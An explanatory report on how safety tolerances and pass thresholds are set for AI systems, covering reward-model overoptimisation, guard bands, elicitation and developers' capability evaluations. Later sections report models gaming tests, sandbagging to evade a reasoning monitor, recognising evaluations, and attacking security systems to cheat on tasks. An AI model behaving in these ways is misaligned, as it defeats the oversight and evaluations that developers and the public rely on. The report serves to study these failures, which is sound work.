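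The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, set up a programme to show that such guarantees are practical. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the original 2024 plan was to use frontier AI in business-critical and safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA dropped plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected AI progress to supply many of the needed capabilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a focus on tools and cybersecurity. That seems a sensible place to start, because a program's behaviour is much easier to model accurately than a person's.

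### Combining tolerances of different kinds

A real guarantee often has several tolerances in different units. Suppose a proof shows that a modelled car always stops with 0.05 m to spare. The solver's slack may use up 0.01 m of that margin. The speed sensor errs by up to 0.01 m/s, and each 1 m/s of error changes the stopping distance by 2 m, so the sensor may use up another 0.02 m, leaving 0.02 m.

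The limits used in this calculation may not always hold. Suppose one test shows with 97.5% confidence that the sensor exceeds its limit in at most 0.1% of stops, and another shows with the same confidence that the brakes are weaker than the model assumes in at most 0.2%. As with the robot's safety layers, the failure rates add up, and so do the α values. The combined result guarantees with 95% confidence that the car has at least 0.02 m to spare in at least 99.7% of stops. Distances can be added to each other once they are in the same unit, but not to failure rates.

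This union bound loses little if the total probability of failure is small. It suffices when the list of possible failures is complete and each bound applies under the conditions of use. It may become useless over a long run, because a 0.1% risk per step adds up to a bound of 100% over 1,000 steps.

It can also fail when one part changes the conditions for another. If a faulty sensor makes the car brake at speeds outside the range of the brake tests, the 0.2% no longer applies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists methods for building systems from smaller verified components as a research direction. Such methods have to show that each component's output stays within the range covered by the next component's guarantee.

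When components back each other up, harm occurs only if all of them fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and do so independently, both fail at most once in n² cases. They suggest that this could apply to several models that look for malicious inputs. But Littlewood and Strigini explain why independence is usually a bad assumption, even for programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

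Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures were independent, 0.01% of attacks would get past both. Now suppose 1% of attacks are hard, and each detector independently misses 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Each still misses about 1% overall, but about 0.81% of attacks get past both, 81 times as many as before. Without evidence about how often the detectors miss the same attacks, the only safe upper limit on the share that gets past both is 1%, the miss rate of a single detector.

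### Why a low average error can mislead training

These calculations assume that nothing steers a system towards its errors, but training often does. Developers commonly train a language model with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate each response. The language model learns to produce responses with high predicted ratings, and some of those ratings are high because the reward model is wrong.

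Suppose a model has 1,000 possible responses to a prompt, all equally likely. The reward model correctly scores 999 of them between 0 and 0.9. The other response is harmful and should score 0, but the reward model gives it 1. The average error is 0.001, yet a system that always chooses the highest-scoring response gives the harmful one every time.

Weaker optimisation has a smaller effect. If a system samples k responses and returns the one with the highest score, and each sample has a 0.1% chance of being the harmful response that scores highest, the system returns that response with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001)^k. This is 0.1% for one sample, 1% for ten, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The same formula applies to repeated use, but here a single request can involve all k samples.

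*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves when this can happen. It measures a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by its *regret*, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best possible, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. It measures the reward model's error as an average over a data distribution.

Their positive result is that, when the data cover every combination of situation and action, a small enough average error keeps regret within any permitted level. For a single choice, if the rarest action makes up a share m of the data and the average error is e, choosing the highest-scoring action loses at most e/m. When m is tiny, the average error must be far smaller than the permitted loss. If the rarest action makes up a millionth of the data, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0000001.

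The negative result first fixes the average error at some value e. Suppose a bad policy uses only actions that together make up less than a share e of the data. A reward model can give all of those actions the maximum reward and be correct about everything else. Its average error is then below e, as a share of the reward's range, but the bad policy is optimal under that model. If there are more than 1/e bad policies with no actions in common, the actions of at least one must make up less than a share e of the data, however the developer collects it. In a large environment, a fixed average error may therefore not rule out a bad policy.

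Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain with this kind of penalty. An example with the standard penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows why. Suppose ordinary responses are worth 0.3 and are scored correctly. A harmful response is worth 0 but scores 1, and the original model gives it one time in a million, so the average error is one in a million. Training with the penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/λ), up to a common factor, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The trained model gives the harmful response about 0.1% of the time with λ = 0.1, and 55% of the time with λ = 0.05.

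A guarantee still holds under optimisation if the amount of optimisation is strictly limited. Choosing the best of k samples can make any response at most k times as likely as before, so the average error on the chosen responses is at most k times the original average. The loss in true reward, compared with the original model, is then at most (k + 1) times the original average error. With an average error of 0.001 and 16 samples, the loss is at most 0.017. Limiting the largest error instead of the average also works, because no response can then have an error above the limit. The distinction also matters for a world model. If its error of 0.02 m per step is only an average, a planner that searches for efficient routes may find places where the error is much larger.

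Dalrymple and colleagues would limit optimisation pressure in another way, by requiring a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely. Once the system has done so, it gains nothing by optimising further. However, an error in the specification could still let a harmful action count as fully satisfactory.

Schwarzer and Niekum found this problem in their own method. When they trained a model only to make the forecast accurate, without a safeguard, the model's worst failures became easier to predict but also more likely. In the password game, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of a leak on held-out prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%.

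Their main method therefore uses only changes to a prompt's score that would lower its risk. The score measured only the first token of a response, so they also checked for leaks it couldn't detect. In 8,064 longer responses, the untrained model leaked the password 388 times, including 170 times only after the first token. The trained model never leaked it.

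## Pass thresholds in evaluations of AI models

Most of the tests described so far measure how often a system fails. Before a release, developers also test what a model can do, because a model that never makes a mistake could still help somebody build a weapon. A high score on these tests is worrying, and a developer needs a *pass threshold*, a score below which it treats the model as lacking the dangerous capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In most of these policies, the company describes dangerous levels of capability and uses test results to decide whether a model has reached them.

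### From a feared harm to a pass mark

A test score measures the harm that worries the developer only indirectly. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that the company released in September, covers the threat of a novice using the model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI thinks that one of the main obstacles for novices is laboratory skill, including knowledge that people normally gain only by doing the experiments themselves, so it tests whether the model can supply that knowledge. One of the tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80%, which is the score a group of experts gets if their most common answer to each question counts as the group's answer.

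Results like this one determine whether OpenAI treats a model as having "High" capability. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the next level, "Critical", needs safeguards even during development.

Each step from the threat to the decision can go wrong in its own way:

| Step | In this example | What could be wrong |
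| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat to capability | Novices lack laboratory skill | Another obstacle, such as getting the materials, may matter more |
| Capability to proxy test | 60 multiple-choice questions | Picking the right answer is easier than guiding a real experiment |
| Test to score | 63.33%, or 90% after an adjustment | Chance, refusals, or a poor attempt to get the model's best work |
| Score to threshold | 80%, from a group of experts | A novice may need less help than that, or more |
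| Threshold to decision | Stronger safeguards before release | The safeguards may not work |

The two scores in the table differ because of refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, which is below the threshold. It refused to answer another 16 or gave deliberately incomplete answers to them. OpenAI counts these as correct to get a cautious upper limit, which raises the score to 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Without an adjustment, training a model to refuse would make it look less capable, although someone who got around the training could still use what the model knows.

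More realistic tests remove some of these steps. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes simulations in which novices carry out the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The testers then compare the success rates. But such tests take a lot of time, and chance can strongly affect the result of a small one. Suppose that 6 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 12% of the time.

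### Ruling a danger out or showing that it is present

A test can rule out a danger if any model capable of the real task would also pass the test. The test therefore has to be easier than the real task. In one of OpenAI's tests for Critical biological capability, the model receives laboratory results for about half of a set of small changes to a human protein, SHP2, and predicts the results for the rest. Designing a dangerous new protein would be much harder, so a low score is some evidence that the model can't do it. A high score would show much less, because a model that predicts such results well may still be unable to design anything.

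Showing that a danger is present takes a test about as hard as the real task. If a model breaks into the current version of a well-protected web browser, that leaves little doubt about the danger, but a model that fails may still succeed against a different target.

Tests of the first kind stop being useful as models improve, because a high score doesn't rule anything out. OpenAI used four tests for High biological capability and is considering retiring two for this reason. It has already retired two cybersecurity tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that this undermines the companies' safety policies, because the companies justify releases partly by pointing to upper limits on risk. It suggests measuring models on problems nobody has solved yet. Such problems can reveal new capabilities but are poor at ruling out dangers, since a dangerous model may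 well fail them too.

### Sampling error and guard bands

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model can solve fewer than half of all tasks of some kind. The developer tests it on 40 of them, and it solves 16, or 40%. This is under the limit, but the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 25% to 57%, so the true rate could still be half or more. A model that can solve exactly half of all such tasks would solve 16 or fewer out of 40 about 13% of the time.

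To reject a success rate of 50% with at most a 5% chance of error, the developer can allow no more than 14 solved tasks. A model with a true success rate of 50% would solve 14 or fewer in 4.0% of tests, but 15 or fewer in 7.7%, which is above the 5% allowed. The gap between the limit of 20 tasks and the pass mark of 14 is a *guard band*, which allows for measurement error.

The idea comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The grocery scale in the OIML guide may be off by at most 0.5 g under a 1 kg weight. If the inspector's measurement has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 g, the inspector might accept only readings between 999.7 g and 1,000.3 g. Without other information about the scale, a reading at the edge of this narrower range means there is about a 98% chance that the scale meets the 0.5 g limit. ISO/IEC (2012), the same guide under another number, describes the choice of range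 as a balance between the *consumer's risk* of accepting a bad item and the *producer's risk* of rejecting a good one.

For a dangerous capability, the public bears the consumer's risk and the developer bears the producer's. The table shows how a guard band shifts the balance in the 40-task test:

| Model's true success rate | Chance of passing if it may solve up to 19 | Chance of passing if it may solve up to 14 |
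| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 99% | 81% |
| 40% | 87% | 32% |
| 50% | 44% | 4% |
| 60% | 7% | Under 1% |

Without the guard band, a model at the limit passes 44% of the time. With it, a model with a true rate of 40%, comfortably below the limit, fails about two times in three, and the developer may then pay for safeguards that the model doesn't need. More tasks reduce both risks. With 400 tasks, the pass mark is 183, or about 46%, and a model with a true rate of 40% passes 99% of the time. The tasks have to be different, because running the same 40 many times averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck in choosing those 40.

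If the developer instead wants to show that the success rate is above 50%, the model has to solve at least 26 of the 40. A result from 15 to 25 neither rules out the danger nor shows that it is present, so somebody has to decide what happens by default.

The comparison with a grocery scale is limited because ISO/IEC's method is for items with a single measurable property that has an essentially unique true value. A model's success rate depends on the tools it gets, how many attempts it is allowed and how much work the testers put in, so it may not have the single true value that the guard band depends on.

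### Buffers in the developers' policies

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets "alert thresholds" to give a warning before a model reaches them. The gap between the two has to allow for progress until the next full assessment. For example, if the critical level corresponds to a score of 60% and scores may rise by ten points between assessments, the alert threshold can be no higher than 50%, and it has to be lower still to allow for sampling error.

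If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind investigates how close it is to the critical level. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the company may change the threshold. This can be sensible, because an alert that has already gone off can't warn of further progress. But the error rates in the table above hold only if the tester fixed the pass mark before seeing the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro recently reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page on a site that tracks changes to companies' documents.

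Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes some of this year's changes but objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It also dropped other specific rules, including tests chosen in advance and a requirement to use 1% of computing power on getting the model's best performance. It argued that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the science was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. The second argument is a bit odd, since greater uncertainty about a measurement is normally a reason for a larger guard band. Anthropic now has to make a case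 that risks are low, and it states its thresholds in words. It says it can't yet give much detail in advance about which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

One of the thresholds, for models that automate AI research, does contain numbers. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so a combined measure of computing power and efficiency that normally grows ninefold in a year would have to grow 81-fold.

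Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. Under the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down, leaving the overall pace the same. Anthropic's reason is that the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. This fits the threshold's purpose, which is to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. However, it also means that humanity's dependence on AI for research could grow quickly while the measured pace stays level. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

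Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations unless its competitors do or it has a clear lead.

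### Where OpenAI's numbers come from

OpenAI gives the most detail about individual pass marks, which it calls "indicative thresholds". The table shows the four tests for High biological capability. In the last column, refusals count as correct answers.

| Test | Source of the threshold | Threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 78th percentile of 36 experts, rounded up | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
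| Errors in published protocols | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests after the adjustment, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI added that laboratory studies with people might eventually change this conclusion.

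The thresholds also have sampling errors. Even if the 12 experts were a random sample of all experts, there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that none of them was in the top fifth. That would make the threshold too low, which is the cautious direction, but a sample with too many top experts would make it too high. A guard band based only on the number of questions does not cover this sampling error.

It is also unclear why the 80th percentile is the right level. A model that is only as good as an average expert might still give a novice dangerous help, and a novice might fail even with excellent advice, because following it takes practice. OpenAI based these numbers on what experts can do, without calculating how much risk to society a given score implies.

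For Critical biological capability, the thresholds depend even more on opinion. Three of the four tests are new, and OpenAI writes that setting a threshold is difficult for each of them. It set these thresholds using internal discussions, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for one test, a statistical baseline. Astra didn't reach any of the four thresholds, and it fell well short on the three new tests. In the SHP2 test, for example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. It came closer on the older test, in which the model predicts how well altered virus shells package their genetic material. It scored 0.528 there against a threshold of 0.600, so a fairly small error in that threshold could change the result. The results of the other three tests would change only if their thresholds had large errors.

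A proxy test can fail even when the threshold is reasonable. OpenAI has retired a test in which the model had to find which of five protein designs would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model was not supposed to know this. Some intermediate versions of Astra worked it out from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true", though Astra itself scored zero on the test. A model that knows there is one right answer can guess it 20% of the time, and the threshold was only 30%.

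In another retired test, the model designed DNA sequences and a prediction program scored them. OpenAI worried that a model might score better by imitating the program's mistakes, without getting any better at real biology.

### A threshold that no score could decide

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

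Neither condition contains a number, so no benchmark score alone could settle the question. OpenAI used four public benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra scored 100% on it, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from a later year, and used that to succeed.

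OpenAI therefore built a newer version of ExploitBench with 20 serious flaws that became public more recently, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then gave Astra real targets and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

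On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. This was a disputable judgement. The definition of that level refers to many systems, while the main expert tests covered a browser and an operating system. In one set of 226 challenges run by Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's successes were against real browsers and phones, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

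In August the evidence neither ruled out the danger nor showed it was present, and OpenAI chose the cautious default. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of a separate security incident. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with additional safeguards.

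### The charge that scores do not support the conclusions

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published for their models at the time. He mainly criticizes the companies for seldom explaining why their results implied safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI concluded that the model was only close to the High level and did not say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind gave scores on six multiple-choice biology tests without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests mattered for the decision.

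High pass marks have a reasonable defence. In a reply to the post, one reader argued that current tests leave out much of what real work requires, such as long-term memory and learning on the job. A model might then need to score far higher than an expert on a test before it is as useful as one in practice. A company that sets a high threshold for this reason should say so and give evidence for the size of the gap between test performance and practical usefulness.

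The developers have answered some of the criticism. OpenAI now publishes thresholds for its biology tests and explains where they came from, a clear improvement on what Stein-Perlman described, but it does this less well for some other tests. In one test of whether models can speed up AI research, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments (78.05%), which OpenAI reports is below its threshold for High capability. The 95% interval for that score runs from about 62% to 89%, so the score alone can show that Astra is below the threshold only if the threshold is above roughly 89%.

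Anthropic says its most accurate tests change too often to be specified in advance. That explains why the company doesn't publish a list of tests years ahead, but it is a weaker reason for not choosing a pass mark shortly before running a test. Anthropic also promises reports that explain its reasoning about each threat, and it acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

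*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that a policy commits a company to very little if it specifies neither the tests nor how confident the company must be in their results. Astra shows that a company can still act cautiously under such a policy, but outsiders could not have predicted that caution from the policy.

### Weak elicitation

*Elicitation* means getting a model's best performance, for example by giving it better tools, software and instructions. Poor elicitation produces a score that is too low, which makes the model look safer than it is. Stein-Perlman gives the example of a Meta model that scored 5% on a set of cybersecurity tasks when Meta tested it, and 100% when other researchers repeated the test with better elicitation. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's test was not valid evidence of that.

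Anthropic scored one model at 0.21 and its successor at 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks. METR had previously scored the older model at 0.51. The difference between the older model's two scores, which was due to elicitation, was about ten times the difference between the models, although Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

A guard band offers little protection here. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with the testers' tools and would solve 60% with better ones. It passes the 40-task test, with its pass mark of 14, 81% of the time. It passes the 400-task test almost every time, so the larger sample only makes the testers more confident in the wrong answer.

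Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, and developers could report test results the same way. Google DeepMind accepts that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, so it wants cautious tests for misuse. For AI research, it expects no one to try harder than the company itself, so it also uses evidence of how much its models speed up its own work. OpenAI describes its results as a lower limit on what Astra can do, which makes it harder to use a low score as proof that a capability is missing.

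### How many attempts to allow

Repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success, just as repeated use raises the chance of at least one failure. A model that solves a task on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Anthropic once planned to give models ten attempts at each task and count it as passed if any succeeded. According to Stein-Perlman, the reasoning was that a developer or user can probably improve a 10% success rate without much difficulty. The test would still miss about a third of the tasks that a model solves 10% of the time.

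Whether a model exceeds a limit can depend on whether the evaluation measures its average success rate or counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Irregular's tests for OpenAI include ten long attack scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of them at least once, but its average success rate was only 27%, so it would exceed a 50% limit on scenarios solved but not on average success rate. Astra would exceed the limit on both measures, with nine scenarios solved and an average of 59%.

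Whether to measure success over one attempt or several depends on the threat. Someone who attacks a computer can often try many times and sees at once when an attempt works, so several attempts are realistic. Someone following laboratory instructions may not learn about a mistake for weeks, so the success rate of a single attempt is more informative. A pass mark therefore needs to specify a number of attempts that fits the threat.

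### Models that recognise a test or hide their ability

A model may also score below its ability on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To test whether Astra could do this, OpenAI instructed it to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A guard band based on the sampling error for 400 questions, about four percentage points, would not cover this 16-point drop.

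OpenAI also tested whether a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would detect deliberate wrong answers. When Astra was told to avoid detection, the monitor caught less than 11% of them, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment measures whether Astra can hide its ability when told to, but doesn't show how often it would do so without being told.

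A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem mainly for tests of behaviour. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. But the usual statistical argument assumes that a system behaves the same way in the test as in use, which is hard to defend if the system can often tell the two apart.

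OpenAI faced this difficulty when it tested whether Astra would cheat on a very hard task by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Better training is a plausible explanation, but a model that recognised it was being tested might produce the same result. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its report, saying that the absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings and that readers should take the evidence of test awareness into account.

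### Perplexity as a shared limit

Tests of particular dangers are hard to compare between companies, so OpenAI has proposed using a more general measure. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

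perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each actual next token).

If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Measuring perplexity requires no human graders, and a long text has so many tokens that the sampling error is small. There is also no ceiling at which every model gets full marks, although no model can predict text perfectly. However, perplexity is a proxy for capability. Models that predict text better have usually been more capable, but a limit on perplexity controls danger only if this remains true when companies have a reason to keep their models within the limit.

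Jared Kaplan of Anthropic doubted this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI on it. But he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

A developer could game the perplexity measure by giving half of the total probability to an even spread over the whole vocabulary and the other half to the model's own predictions. In the example above, perplexity would rise from 4 to nearly 8, making the model look much weaker. But the order of the tokens from most to least likely would stay the same, so a model that always picks the most likely token would give the same answers. Rules about how companies calculate perplexity could prevent this trick.

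The objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer with rules, because such training can make a model better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the limit could keep increasing its model's abilities this way without changing the model's perplexity. Before using perplexity as a limit, companies would need to know how well it predicts dangerous abilities in models trained with very different amounts of reinforcement learning.

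## Grounds for choosing a tolerance

Every tolerance, including a limit on perplexity, needs a number and a reason for choosing it. The reason is usually one of four: the harm the tolerance permits, the precision of the measurement, custom in the field, or what the method can achieve. These can lead to very different numbers for the same system, and only the first concerns whether the tolerance is safe.

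### Working back from an acceptable harm

Suppose that one serious harm a year is acceptable from a chatbot that handles a billion requests a day, and that one failure in 10,000 leads to serious harm. The chatbot may then fail 10,000 times a year, or about 27 times a day. It handles 365 billion requests a year, so the permitted failure rate is

p = 10,000 / 365 billion,

or about 2.7 in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 110 million tests without a failure. The general formula is

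p = H / (N · h),

where H is the number of serious harms permitted per year, N is the number of requests per year, and h is the share of failures that lead to serious harm.

| Assumptions | Permitted failure rate | Clean tests for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 2.7 in 100 million | 110 million |
| Ten times as many requests | 2.7 in a billion | 1.1 billion |
| One failure in 100 leads to serious harm | 2.7 in 10 billion | 11 billion |
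| One failure in a million leads to serious harm | 2.7 in a million | 1.1 million |
| One serious harm per century is acceptable | 2.7 in 10 billion | 11 billion |

The developer can count requests, so N is fairly reliable, although its future growth is uncertain. The value of h is mostly a guess. To estimate it from experience, somebody would have to trace failures to their consequences. If h is one in 10,000, observing ten serious harms would take about 100,000 failures, or ten years' worth at the permitted rate. Investigators would also fail to connect some harms with the chatbot. And h is an average over very different failures. Someone who tricks the chatbot into giving dangerous instructions is much more likely to act on them than someone who gets them by accident.

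H is a decision about values, and "one a year" doesn't fully specify it. An average of one harm a year means a 37% chance of none in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more. The formula also counts every serious harm equally, whether it kills one person or a thousand, while some regulators set stricter limits for larger accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which reviews how other industries set limits on risk, gives the example of Dutch nuclear regulation. Its limit for an accident that kills 10 people is a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. The limit becomes a hundred times stricter with each tenfold increase in deaths, so it is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000.

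A harm budget also has to cover all the dangers together. A developer who permits one serious harm a year from each of ten kinds of failure has permitted ten a year in total. US rocket launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, including falling debris. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total.

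### What the other grounds would permit

Now suppose the developer chooses the same chatbot's maximum failure rate on one of the other grounds. It might ignore failure rates below 0.5% because the automatic grader's false-alarm rate is uncertain by half a percentage point. It might choose 1% because that is the usual limit in the field. Or it might choose 0.003% because it can run 100,000 tests, which is enough to support that limit.

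| Ground | Permitted failure rate | Serious harms per year at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | 0.0000027% | 1 |
| Precision of the measurement | 0.5% | About 180,000 |
| Custom | 1% | 365,000 |
| What the method can achieve | 0.003% | About 1,100 |

Measurement precision can justify a minimum size for some tolerances. If a car's speed sensor errs by up to 0.1 m/s, a robustness certificate with a smaller radius around the sensor's reading may not cover the car's true speed. Precision also helps determine the width of a guard band. But it can't determine where the limit should be, and it doesn't justify accepting failures that the grader can't detect, because those failures still harm people.

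A customary tolerance makes results comparable. If every researcher certifies images at 8/255, a reader can tell which method does better, and nobody can pick the radius that makes their own model look best. These benefits don't depend on 8/255 being the right radius, and researchers seem to have chosen it for convenience. The usual confidence levels have a similar history. The common error levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3% became established "without any rigid theoretical justification", according to a statistics textbook that the philosopher Richard Rudner quotes in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953).

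Customs also differ from place to place. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Even so, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The first figure comes from British rules for transporting dangerous substances. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat a probability of 1 in a billion per year as unacceptable.

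A customary tolerance can also drift if the baseline it is measured against changes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how AI developers judge a new model by the risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each model may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor can be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every comparison looked acceptable.

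The fourth ground is what the method can achieve. An engineer may choose a δ that lets the solver finish in a day, or a radius small enough to certify. The result is worth reporting, since a weak guarantee is better than none, but the tolerance then depends on the budget. A developer who can run ten times as many tests will set a limit ten times lower, even though the harm from each failure hasn't changed.

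Safety regulators do base tolerances on what is practicable, but often with a ceiling. Under the British principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", a company has to keep reducing a risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Many industries apply this only below a threshold, above which the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, that threshold is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable". Practicability determines what a company must do between those two numbers, which are themselves limits on harm.

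### Whether declaring a pass is a value judgement

Even a tester who only wants to report facts has to choose how much evidence is enough. Rudner argued that this choice is ethical. No amount of evidence completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". We would want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*, a term that *Inductive Risk and Values* traces to Carl Hempel.

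In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor may want to give it to children and a vet to monkeys, and no single verdict on the batch suits them both.

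For example, suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the batch is bad. If a bad batch would do 100 times as much harm to monkeys as a good one does good, vaccinating them is worthwhile as long as the chance is below about 1%. If the ratio for children is 10,000, the chance must be below about 0.01% for vaccination to be worthwhile. So the vet should use the vaccine and the doctor shouldn't, even though they agree about the evidence.

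Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.1% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.1%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that the difficulties with his view might be fatal.

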